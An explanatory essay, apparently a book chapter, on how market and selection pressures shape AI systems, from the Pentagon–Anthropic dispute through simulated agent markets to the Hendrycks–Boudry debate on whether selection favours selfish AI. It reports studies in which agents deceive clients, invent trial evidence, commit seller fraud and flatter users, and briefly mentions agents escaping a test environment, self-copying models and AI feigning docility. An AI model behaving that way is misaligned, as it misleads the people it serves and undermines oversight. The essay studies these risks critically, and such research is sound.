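The dispute gives some support to the claim that a powerful buyer can remove limits its suppliers want to keep. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions for the Pentagon, Google accepted weaker terms than it had sought, and Fortune (2026) reported that only Anthropic had refused the "any lawful purpose" language.

The contract alone would have given the Pentagon limited power over Anthropic. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. Most of the pressure therefore came from the government's power to discourage other customers, which an ordinary large buyer does not have. Anthropic's estimate includes the effects of wider bans that Lin later struck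 down.

Consumers pushed in the other direction. After OpenAI announced its deal, users moved Claude ahead of ChatGPT to first place in Apple's App Store, and OpenAI published its contract terms under pressure, according to The Decoder. On 2 March OpenAI announced an additional clause against domestic surveillance. The timing suggests the public reaction helped bring about the clause, although OpenAI says the Pentagon already shared its aim. App Store rankings reflect recent downloads, so they don't show how many people were still using Claude a few months later.

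More than 580 Google employees urged the company's chief executive to reject a classified deal of this kind, but Google confirmed one the next day.

Anthropic's later success does not show that its restrictions helped its business. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, the company raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in the largest stock market listing to date, but claims its exclusion has cost it billions in lost business. Investors may have bought the shares because Claude writes good code, and revenue can grow for the same reason. Measuring the effect of the dispute would require knowing why customers joined or left. The business customers Lin describes were worried about being associated with Anthropic, and a company that wants help with bookkeeping has little reason to pay extra for a ban on autonomous weapons.

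Refusing was easier for Anthropic because it had enough other customers to survive losing the Pentagon's business. A supplier that sold mainly to the military would have had a much harder choice. The government also still wanted some of Anthropic's products. In April, according to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.

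## Simulated markets of competing AI agents

The Pentagon knew which contract terms it wanted to remove, and Anthropic knew that refusing could be expensive, but selection can also act on agents that have no information about its criteria. Researchers can study this in simulated markets, where they set the payment rules, run the same market several times and read everything the agents write.

Pilgrim and colleagues built a simple market in which 20 AI agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, which started as reworded versions of one plain instruction to answer the questions.

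### Two ways of paying for answers

In each round, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) they wrote.

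An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. The software then randomly picked one of the five most profitable survivors, had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation", and gave the new prompt to a replacement agent that started with 1,000 units. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. The balance changes below follow from the payment rules and the average results.

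| | Accuracy market | Token market |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 |
| Average balance change in the first round | 100 − 0.63 × 500 = −215 | 100 − 309 = −209 |
| Average balance change in the last round | 100 − 0.06 × 500 = +70 | 100 − 160 = −60 |

At the initial rates, the average agent in either market would go bankrupt in the fifth round. To break even, an agent needed 80% accuracy in the accuracy market, or answers of no more than 100 tokens in the token market. The average agent in the token market never broke even. But selection only requires some agents to do better than others, so it can work even if all of them are losing money. An agent losing 60 units a round lasts until the 17th round, which gives its prompt much longer to be copied than if it went bankrupt in the fifth.

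### Why accuracy fell when nobody priced it

Pilgrim and colleagues turned off the model's separate reasoning mode, so an agent could work through a multiplication only by writing out the steps. Without the steps, the model usually got the answer wrong. But in the token market, each step cost money and a correct answer earned no more than a wrong one, so agents whose prompts discouraged writing out steps survived longer and supplied more of the copies.

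Selection on token use therefore also lowered accuracy, because the two traits were correlated. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between average accuracy and average token use was 0.82. It was nearly as strong among agents that had faced no selection, so it came from how the model does arithmetic, not from the market.

The Price equation expresses the same point. Suppose that accuracy rises by b for each extra token, and that any other differences in accuracy are unrelated to survival. Then

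Cov(w, accuracy) = b × Cov(w, tokens).

In the token market, agents that wrote more left fewer successors, so the covariance on the right is negative. Since b is positive, selection also lowers accuracy, even though payment doesn't depend on accuracy.

The prompts that survived late in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". Those in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations" and "you think out loud".

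Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had access to the payment rule. The agents also had no memory, received no feedback on their answers, and had no information that they could go bankrupt. The market filled up with agents that gave short, useless answers without anyone intending it.

### The market without selection

Repeated rewriting can change prompts even if no version has an advantage, for example if the model tends to make instructions longer and more careful each time. To measure this, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral condition with no payments. Each round, the software removed two random agents and replaced them with altered copies of other random agents.

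In the neutral condition, accuracy rose from 38% to 67% and token use rose from 310 to 383. Neither change was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but ten runs are too few to rule out a real drift. If there was one, about half of the accuracy market's 57-point gain might have happened without selection. The token market's result is more secure, because accuracy there fell to 10%, while rewriting without selection, if anything, raised it.

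Selection also reduced variety. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single one of the 20 original agents. This never happened in the neutral condition. By the end of those eight runs, a buyer could choose only among 20 sellers with much the same fault.

Anthropic found a similar link between length and quality in a real product. It wrote that Claude Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems but uses more tokens. In April 2026, Anthropic withdrew a length instruction from Claude Code that, among other limits, capped text between the agent's actions at 25 words. Anthropic found the resulting loss of quality because it was testing for one, but nobody in the simulated token market was doing so.

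*Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that models are more likely to recommend honesty when they reason longer before answering. By discouraging long reasoning, a market that charges for tokens could therefore make agents less honest as well as less accurate, though Pilgrim and colleagues tested only arithmetic.

### Training on a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition by retraining models instead of copying prompts. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

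A model wrote two versions of a text about each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members, who each commented on both versions and chose one. In one training method, the model learned to imitate the version that won more votes. In the other, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original on new material.

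In the table, a gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of comparisons with the original model. The flagged texts are pitches that misrepresented the product, or statements and posts containing what El and Zou call disinformation.

| Task and model | Gain, votes only | Gain, votes and comments | Flagged before training | Flagged after, votes only | Flagged after, votes and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
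| Sales, Qwen | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 6.3 | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.4 | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.8 | 2.4 | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* makes the trade-off look more regular than the results behind it. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. When Llama trained on votes alone, its sales rose 6.3 points and its misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The abstract's election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

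Success and deception did not always rise together in the matched results. Qwen's sales pitches had the largest relative increases in misrepresentation but were hardly more successful than before. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their disinformation fell. The clearest evidence of a trade-off between honesty and success comes from Qwen's social media posts, where popularity and disinformation rose sharply under both methods.

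Percentage increases can also mislead when the starting rate is low. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57% after training on votes, but this was an increase of about five pitches in a test set of 1,024.

### What counted as deception

El and Zou used GPT-4o to flag the texts. For disinformation, they asked it only whether a text introduced numbers or quantitative claims that were missing from the source. One social media post counted because it raised the death toll of a bombing in Quetta from 78 to 80. This test would also flag a correct statistic from elsewhere, but would miss a false accusation without a number.

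Populist language, identified by phrases such as "fight for the people", rose in both models, from 27% to 30% in Qwen and from 23% to about 25% in Llama. Such language may be divisive but is not in itself deceptive.

The results also depended on who was in the audience. Members of the main audience had short biographies, some based on film characters. When El and Zou instead used profiles of age, sex, education, income and place of residence, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but the average change in election disinformation was about zero, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

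El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, but not with models trained on randomly chosen drafts, so they had no equivalent of Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition. Some of the changes could therefore come from a model learning to imitate its own writing, regardless of what the audience prefers.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used a task in which false claims are easier to identify. They trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. Another model played a juror who reported the probability of voting to convict, and training rewarded the prosecutor for raising that probability.

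The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six against a juror who was hard to persuade. The agents were not directly rewarded for inventing claims. Misrepresentation and invented evidence tended to go with larger changes in the juror's belief, but so did logical argument, and the reward did not distinguish between them. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in bargaining agents, where pursuing profit and deceiving went together even though deception was not rewarded.

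Not all of the invented claims were deliberate lies. When Wei and colleagues later showed the prosecutor models their own false claims, the models often accepted them as real evidence, and did so more often as training went on. But extra training that made them almost perfect at recognising false claims hardly reduced their use of dishonest tactics. Directly penalising those tactics cut their use by more than half, but the models then became only about a quarter more persuasive during training, compared with at least three quarters without the penalty. A company competing on persuasion alone would therefore have a reason to leave the penalty out.

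### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also adapt by changing its own prompt. In Ying, Dai and colleagues' *Evolving Deception* (2026), pairs of agents compete for contracts that neither can properly fulfil. In one of the 50 scenarios, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days, while the other can finish in 10 but costs at least $6,500. GPT-4o plays the client and sees only what the bidders say.

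After five rounds, an agent reviews the record to work out why it won or lost, then rewrites its instructions once. Unlike the arithmetic agents, it is told its goal and gets feedback. When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, six leading models from 2025 won 2% to 10% of contracts before the rewrite and 20% to 48% after.

Deception was already common before the agents evolved, although Ying and colleagues conclude that it emerges as they evolve. The models told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions before any rewriting, and in 90% to 98% afterwards. With GPT-5, the share of turns containing a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%, and the number of false claims per session rose from about 3.5 to 3.9. Its win rate rose from 6% to 48%, so much of the improvement probably came from better pitches or better-chosen lies rather than from more lies.

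The starting win rates are also hard to interpret. They are identical to those in a separate test where each bidder made a single pitch. In that test, no model won more than 10% of contracts as the first bidder or 4% as the second, even though the client had to choose one of the two. *Evolving Deception* does not explain what happened to the remaining contracts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

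Ying and colleagues also call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In evolutionary theory, a strategy is stable if a rare alternative cannot spread once nearly everyone uses it. Testing that would require many generations in which a few honest agents competed with a deceptive majority, but the agents in this study rewrote their instructions only once.

In a smaller experiment, some agents were advised not to lie because being caught would ruin their reputation. These agents could still win, and Gemini won every contract, but they still lied. They lied in fewer turns, about 40% for some models, though Gemini and Kimi made more false claims in total than agents without the advice. Agents encouraged to deceive did better than those advised not to lie when they took their new instructions to nine unfamiliar scenarios. Qwen won all nine on average when encouraged to deceive, and about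 two thirds when advised not to lie.

No client in the simulation ever receives the work, so a developer who promises a shop in 14 days but needs 21 never has to give a refund or loses the next contract. When human experts read 50 of the transcripts, they chose the same winner as GPT-4o 96% of the time, so a human client with no other information would probably have made the same mistakes.

### Mixed prices and buyers who check

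Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market that priced both accuracy and tokens, but their averages give a rough idea of what would happen. A thorough agent from the end of the accuracy market gets 94% of answers right and uses 443 tokens. A terse agent from the token market gets 10% right and uses 160. If tokens cost one unit each, the thorough agent pays 283 more per question but avoids the fine on an extra 84% of questions. With a fine of F, it does better if

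0.84F > 283, or F > 337.

At the original fine of 500, the thorough agent would therefore have the advantage. But if the buyer checks only some answers and cannot fine the rest, the average penalty falls. The buyer would have to check about 67% of answers to keep the thorough agent ahead. If tokens cost a tenth as much, checking about 7% would be enough.

This calculation considers only two kinds of agent. A market with both prices might select prompts that are accurate for their length, because a correlation of 0.82 still allows for some. The calculation also shows that the token market used extreme prices, since the average answer initially cost three times what it earned. Where computing is cheap compared with the value of a correct answer, even occasional checks could prevent a collapse like the one in the experiment.

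When a customer leaves after a bad answer, the seller loses the profit on their future orders, which also acts as a kind of fine. But the customer has to notice that the answer was bad, which is easier with faulty code than with bad personal advice.

### Repeat custom and reputation

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated a market for expert services, such as repairs, in which only the seller knows what the buyer needs. Four GPT-5.1 sellers dealt with four GPT-5.1 buyers for 16 rounds. Sellers could do too little work, do unnecessary work or charge for work they had not done.

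Repeat dealing brought more buyers into the market, mainly because sellers cut their prices, but sellers continued to commit fraud unless they were instructed to care about buyers' interests as well. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had small and inconsistent effects. Buyers focused on low prices and paid little attention to the incentive those prices gave sellers to cheat. Reputation had more reliable benefits in comparable experiments with people, so human markets may be a poor guide to markets of AI agents.

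A liability rule that forced sellers to solve the buyer's problem worked better. In one-round markets, it led every buyer to take part, although sellers could still overcharge.

Public ratings also have limits. In Yang, Wang and colleagues' *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), AI merchants wrote listings for products from real catalogues and competed for customers. Even when the merchants were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were not supported by the product's record. Some of those features may have been true but missing from the catalogue.

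Yang and colleagues then lowered a merchant's rating when it received more complaints than would be expected from mistaken complaints alone. This protected buyers by moving sales away from dishonest merchants without harming honest ones. But the penalty alone hardly changed what the merchants wrote. They invented fewer features only when a drop in their rating also triggered a note asking them to reconsider what they had done. The reduction was about 60 percentage points for the two models that invented most, and 17 and 34 points for the other two.

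Those merchants stayed in the market however badly they did. If the market had removed the least profitable and copied the rest, as Pilgrim and colleagues did, honest listings might have spread even if no merchant had identified why its sales had fallen. The outcome would depend on whether dishonest merchants lost more from complaints than they gained from the invented features.

Reputation also gives a seller little reason to be honest shortly before it leaves a market. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which negative feedback for eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left. An AI seller that can easily reopen under a new name would be in this position more often.

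In their own simulation, Lei and colleagues found that GPT-4o sellers misrepresented quality when ratings were the only check on them. Deception fell when sellers could put down a deposit to guarantee a claim. A buyer who showed that the claim was false received the deposit, minus the cost of the challenge. This gave buyers a financial reason to check claims, whereas patients who appealed against an insurer's refusal could at best get the care they should have had anyway. Lei and colleagues also cite an experiment with AI sellers and human buyers that had a similar result.

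### When the audience is also a model

El and Zou tested whether success with a simulated audience carried over to people. They showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the original model and one from a trained model. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 56% of 925 choices, close to its result with the simulated audience. So the training made the pitches more appealing to people, at least for sales. Participants never received a product, so they could not punish a false claim.

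More people are shopping through AI agents. El and Zou point out that if software both writes and reads a product description, training on a simulated buyer is close to training on the actual customer. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that AI buyers would give sellers a strong incentive to exaggerate. They showed four AI models an honest listing and one with a single invented feature, and even the model that chose the false listing least often did so in 80% of cases.

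Those buyers saw only the listings. A shopping agent could also consult independent tests, compare the seller's past claims with customers' complaints, or demand a deposit. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the same model was both the juror that could be persuaded and the auditor that found the invented evidence. The auditor had the evidence list and instructions to look for false claims, so a buyer's protection may depend as much on what it can check as on how capable its model is.

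Developers' rules can also block some of this training. OpenAI rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on election material through its service, but let them train it to sell products and attract likes.

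## Open-weight models and the dispute over whether AI evolves

In the simulated token market, software copied and altered the prompts of profitable agents. Developers do something similar with open-weight models when they take a model somebody else has released, train it further on new examples (fine-tuning) and upload the result, which other developers may use as a starting point. If AI systems are evolving anywhere outside a laboratory, it is probably among open-weight models.

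### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the largest public repository of AI models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed the 1.86 million models it held at the time. They built family trees from records in which developers name the model they started from. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 descended from two of those eighteen.

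The researchers treated the written description of each model as its DNA and did not test how the models behave. The description includes metadata, such as the licence, task and languages, and often a longer "model card" covering the model's uses, performance and risks. To compare two models, the researchers counted the terms in each description, gave extra weight to terms that are rare in other descriptions, and calculated how closely the weighted counts matched.

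Models in the same family had much more in common than random pairs. But two siblings (models fine-tuned from the same parent) were on average more alike than a parent and its child. If mutation were random, siblings would be less alike than parent and child. For example, if each child has an 85% chance of keeping its parent's licence and otherwise gets another at random, parent and child agree 85% of the time. Two siblings both keep the licence only about 72% of the time, and they rarely get the same new one.

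Laufer and colleagues infer that the changes have a direction, so siblings move away from their parent in similar ways. For this to explain the result, the direction has to be strong. If each child independently changes a trait with probability m, and all the children that change it make the same change, two siblings agree with probability

(1 − m)² + m².

This is higher than the parent–child figure of 1 − m only if m is above one half. Licences changed in 15% of cases, so siblings could have more similar licences than parent and child only if siblings' licences tended to change together. That could happen if one developer uploaded a batch of models with the same settings.

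Part of the resemblance may also come from Hugging Face's tags. Each fine-tuned model has a tag that names its parent, which its siblings share but the parent lacks. The comparison gives extra weight to rare terms, such as a parent's name.

### What changes between parent and child

Laufer and colleagues found 320,065 pairs in which both parent and child had a recorded licence. About 48,000 of the children had a different licence from their parent. For each pair of the 20 most common licences, they worked out which direction of change was more frequent, then looked for a single order of licences that fitted as many of these directions as possible. The best order fitted 132 of the 140 directions.

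Restrictive licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, tend to come early in this order and more permissive ones later. This is surprising because Gemma's terms require anyone who distributes a modified version to include the same agreement, with its limits on use. Gemma's licence most often changes to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such limits. Changing the stated licence does not cancel Google's terms, so some developers may be offering rights they do not have.

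Laufer and colleagues conclude that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness could produce the same licensing pattern, since developers who pick a familiar licence from a list without reading the parent model's terms will often pick Apache or MIT.

Child models also list fewer languages than their parents, and the changes are overwhelmingly towards English. Their model cards are about half as long, and about 30% of derivative models have cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". A shorter card may mean the developer took less care, or only that the parent's card already explained most of the model.

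These changes in recorded descriptions do not show whether the models' behaviour changed. A developer can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests without changing its licence, language or task. Laufer and colleagues also warn that when Hugging Face changes its forms, the records can change even if the models stay the same.

These differences also don't show selection, because the Price equation treats a difference between parent and child as change in transmission. Selection would mean that models with permissive licences leave more descendants than similar models with restrictive ones, and it could even work against the drift, as it did in Nettle's simulation of songs. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) similarly distinguishes "Darwinian" evolution, or selection among existing variants, from "Lamarckian" evolution, in which later models inherit what earlier ones learned.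 Fine-tuning is mostly Lamarckian, because a developer deliberately adds a trait and the model's descendants start with it.

### What people download

The family trees give every derivative equal weight, including those that nobody uses. Downloads are better evidence of what users choose, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.2 billion of them, made from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025.

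However, raw download counts are a poor measure of use. For example, automatic tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, keep downloading OPT-125M, an old model that few people still use. To reduce such errors, Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day. In many analyses, they also ignored models more than a year old.

In 2022, 79.3% of downloads were of models whose developers disclosed available training data. By 2025, the figure had fallen to 39%. This fits the trend towards thinner documentation, but users did not necessarily prefer secrecy. The average downloaded model in 2025 was 17 times as large as in 2020, and far more of the downloaded models could generate images or video. Because users could choose only from what developers had released, those who wanted these abilities may have had to accept less disclosure. Secrecy would then be a correlated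 trait, one that spread because it came with abilities users wanted.

Longpre and colleagues also describe a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, adapt or repackage other developers' models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the account lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. An intermediary that decides which models to convert for home computers plays an important part in selecting which models spread, even if it has never trained one.

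### The argument that selection favours selfish AI

None of these data show models becoming dangerous. The argument that they will comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, and it has three main premises:

1. AI systems vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others.
2. Competition will prevent people from controlling which traits spread.
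3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

The first premise restates Lewontin's conditions, and hardly anyone in the dispute rejects it. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives conditions under which AI models form a Darwinian population. It counts whole trained models as the members of that population and treats a training run as more like an organism's development.

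To support the second premise, Hendrycks argues that companies and governments have less choice than they seem to. A company that adopts a ruthless AI agent because its rivals would otherwise win is not freely selecting the traits it wants. He therefore sees little use in distinguishing artificial selection from natural selection. As a historical example, he cites the move from programs whose rules people could inspect, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks, which developers accepted were much harder to understand because they performed better.

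In the third premise, "selfish" describes behaviour that helps a system spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it will sometimes do better. An agent that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. He doubts that sources of cooperation in nature, such as kinship and the exchange of favours, would protect people from AI systems that no longer depended on them.

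Several of his predictions have held up well. He wrote that AI systems would benefit from merely appearing useful, which could encourage sycophancy, and that people would be outraged by proposals to destroy systems they found charming. He also expected people to remove oversight after a long period without problems. GPT-4o and the approval requests in Claude Code later provided examples of all three.

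But none of these examples involved a model trying to preserve itself, and people reversed some of the changes. OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o, and Anthropic replaced many of the approvals that users were ignoring with a more effective automatic check. Both companies acted on other evidence despite strong competitive pressure.

### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI systems undergo selection in the minimal sense, which includes deliberate breeding, but his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from wild animals, which nobody breeds.

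Dog breeding involves variation, inheritance and differential reproduction, but it often produces the opposite of selfishness, because breeders have kept gentle, obedient dogs and killed aggressive ones or prevented them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich consider a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. By this standard, today's AI systems are domesticated because people decide which ones to develop and release. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since a weapon that an army has selected for killing would also be fully domesticated.

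Boudry and Friederich also question whether competition makes technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are unsafe. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich say that competition makes technology safer only if consumer preferences, regulation and liability reward safety.

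The aviation example supports only the claim that competition can correct faults when the people who choose the product can recognise them, and with AI they often can't. A plane crash is public, it harms the airline's customers, and investigators look for the cause. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o was a little like this, because users could see the flattery and complain. But hospitals seldom noticed the patients that Epic's sepsis model missed, and insurers can profit from wrongly refusing claims.

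The disagreement is partly about words. By Hendrycks's definition, GPT-4o was selfish if its charm led users to defend it. Boudry and Friederich would say that calling it selfish adds nothing, just as it adds nothing to say that a spaniel's genes manipulate people through its floppy ears. Both descriptions fit what happened, but they lead to different expectations. Someone who sees GPT-4o as selfish may expect it to start resisting control by other means, but seeing it as a product that people found likeable gives no particular reason to expect this.

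Hendrycks also objects that a selfish AI system could understand how people were judging it and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system must already be selfish, so its deception cannot explain how selfishness evolved. This is a fair reply to an argument about evolution, but it offers little reassurance, since they acknowledge that an AI system could become deceptive in other ways and still cause a catastrophe.

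### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by two biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), introduced the distinction between breeder scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which they do not. The three researchers worry that AI development is moving from breeding towards an ecosystem.

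One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites the code of its own programming agents and saves promising new versions. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce, so the system still has breeders. But control over the criteria doesn't guarantee control over the result. Pilgrim and colleagues set the rules of their simulated market, and it still filled up with useless answers that nobody wanted.

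Open-weight models are a harder case. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues write that so many people copy and modify models that the process looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that this only means there are many breeders. He points out that medieval farmers had no central plan for their crops either, and that breeders developed many different kinds of dogs. He thinks AI systems are less likely to all develop one dangerous trait if they have many different breeders.

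The Hugging Face data give some reason to doubt this last point. Thousands of developers changed licences without a central plan, yet mostly in the same direction. Independent selectors produce variety only if they want different things or work under different conditions, and a shared incentive or a convenient default can lead them all to make similar choices. But licence changes don't show how models behave, and nothing in these data suggests that open-weight models are becoming selfish.

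Müller and colleagues add that even if developers select for docility, others may later select for engagement or the ability to evade filters. Boudry agrees but compares this to tobacco companies, which made cigarettes more addictive for profit and accepted the harm. Chai fits his description because the company chose to reward replies that kept users talking. Regulators would therefore know whom to hold responsible. Whether we call Chai a breeder or part of an ecosystem does not change the effect on users.

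### What a breeder can see

Boudry published a shorter version of his case as a commentary in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where *Evolvable AI* had appeared. In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered that breeding can go wrong too. They argued that as AI systems become more complex, people will be able to judge them only by their "phenotype", or outward behaviour, and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails badly once in 100,000 conversations. A company that tests it in 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. If the model then had 100 million conversations a day after release, it would fail badly about 1,000 times a day.

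Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that breeders will see only outward behaviour but says this was true of all domestication until recently. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing genetics. He and Friederich had also mentioned potato varieties that unexpectedly turned poisonous. But the comparison leaves out scale. A farmer who grew a poisonous potato could destroy the crop before most people had tasted it, while a company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of users within days.

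The two sides also disagree about whether greater intelligence makes AI harder to control. Müller and colleagues argue that farm animals were easy to control partly because breeders selected for milk or wool rather than intelligence. AI developers, they argue, do select for intelligence, which narrows the gap that lets humans stay in charge. Boudry replies that chess programs are now far better than any grandmaster and no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent with passwords and internet access can do much more.

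A reader's comment on Boudry's later essay gives an example of such agents. Agents using OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. This counts against Boudry's view that AI systems do only what people ask, although the agents did not need an evolved desire for freedom to do it. It also falls short of an ecosystem scenario, which would require escaped agents to keep making copies that differ from one another in ways that affect which copies survive.

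Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which models copied themselves without explicit instruction, or broke into other computers to make copies. They say these abilities did not evolve but could make an ecosystem scenario possible. Once a population of self-copying models existed, attempts to destroy it would favour the copies that were hardest to destroy, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees but expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good.

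They also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious harm. Boudry objects that people who invoke it often ignore the harm of going without a technology. For example, Denmark and other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots during the pandemic, though Covid-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine did.

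This dispute matters less for a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which both sides support. The ban would sacrifice few benefits, so even someone who dislikes the precautionary principle can accept it. Deciding when less extreme systems need similar controls is harder, and Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for measurable limits.

### Are consumers good breeders?

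The economist Tyler Cowen thinks consumers mostly select AI systems well. His March 2026 Marginal Revolution post, *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, compares buying AI with choosing a mate. Some women may prefer unfaithful men, and if their sons are also unfaithful and have many children, the preference can spread even though it makes the women unhappy. Cowen sees nothing comparable in consumer AI, because people buy the next version of a model only if the last one pleased them. He expects pressure towards usefulness and sycophancy, and calls the overall effect "relatively benign".

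Cowen's argument is weakest where it infers that what pleases people is good for them, since the two differed slightly in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots. The argument also covers only people who choose a system for themselves. It doesn't cover a patient whose hospital bought the software, or the other person in a quarrel when a chatbot tells a user they were right.

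Cowen makes an exception for the armed forces, which he expects to select for obedience. He thinks the danger then comes from people who give bad orders, not from the models. The Pentagon's demand to use Claude for all lawful purposes fits his prediction about obedience, although the Pentagon seems to have chosen between suppliers mainly by their contract terms and how far it trusted them. Cowen also suggests that a large consumer market could counterbalance military demand. Anthropic's case is some evidence for this, since its many other customers meant it could afford to refuse the Pentagon.

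### How closed models inherit traits

Companies that keep their models closed do not publish records of which model was built from which, but their new models can still inherit traits from old ones. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes four kinds of inertia that could carry a model's behaviour into its successors.

| Kind of inertia | How it preserves a trait | Main limit |
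|---|---|---|
| Direct | Companies train new models on text written by older ones, and on web pages that describe them | Developers can train away specific behaviours that they notice |
| Institutional | Staff have already agreed on the current rules, tested them and built training methods around them | It holds back large changes more than small ones |
| User and developer | People get used to a model's manner, and other software relies on what it will refuse | It affects only existing kinds of use |
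| Norm-setting | The public expects certain conduct, such as political impartiality, and objects if it disappears | It may weaken if more companies train models that behave differently |

Direct inertia is the closest to biological inheritance because a trait can continue without anyone wanting it to. Forethought cites experiments in which a "student" model picked up a "teacher" model's intentions from its answers, even after researchers had removed every example of the teacher acting on those intentions. A company that trains a new model on an older model's best solutions to maths problems could also pass on some of the older model's attitudes.

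Forethought gives GPT-4o as an example of user inertia because OpenAI found the model hard to drop. But OpenAI did eventually drop it, so this kind of inertia can delay a change without preventing it. Inertia is probably strongest for traits that neither users nor testers notice, since nobody will ask the company to remove them.

Forethought suggests that companies prepare training data and tests for behaviour they may later want, so that they can change course quickly. It doesn't recommend trying to eliminate inertia, because some inertia is useful. For example, if people expect chatbots to be politically impartial, a government that demanded a partisan one would face more opposition.

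### Who can stop the copying?

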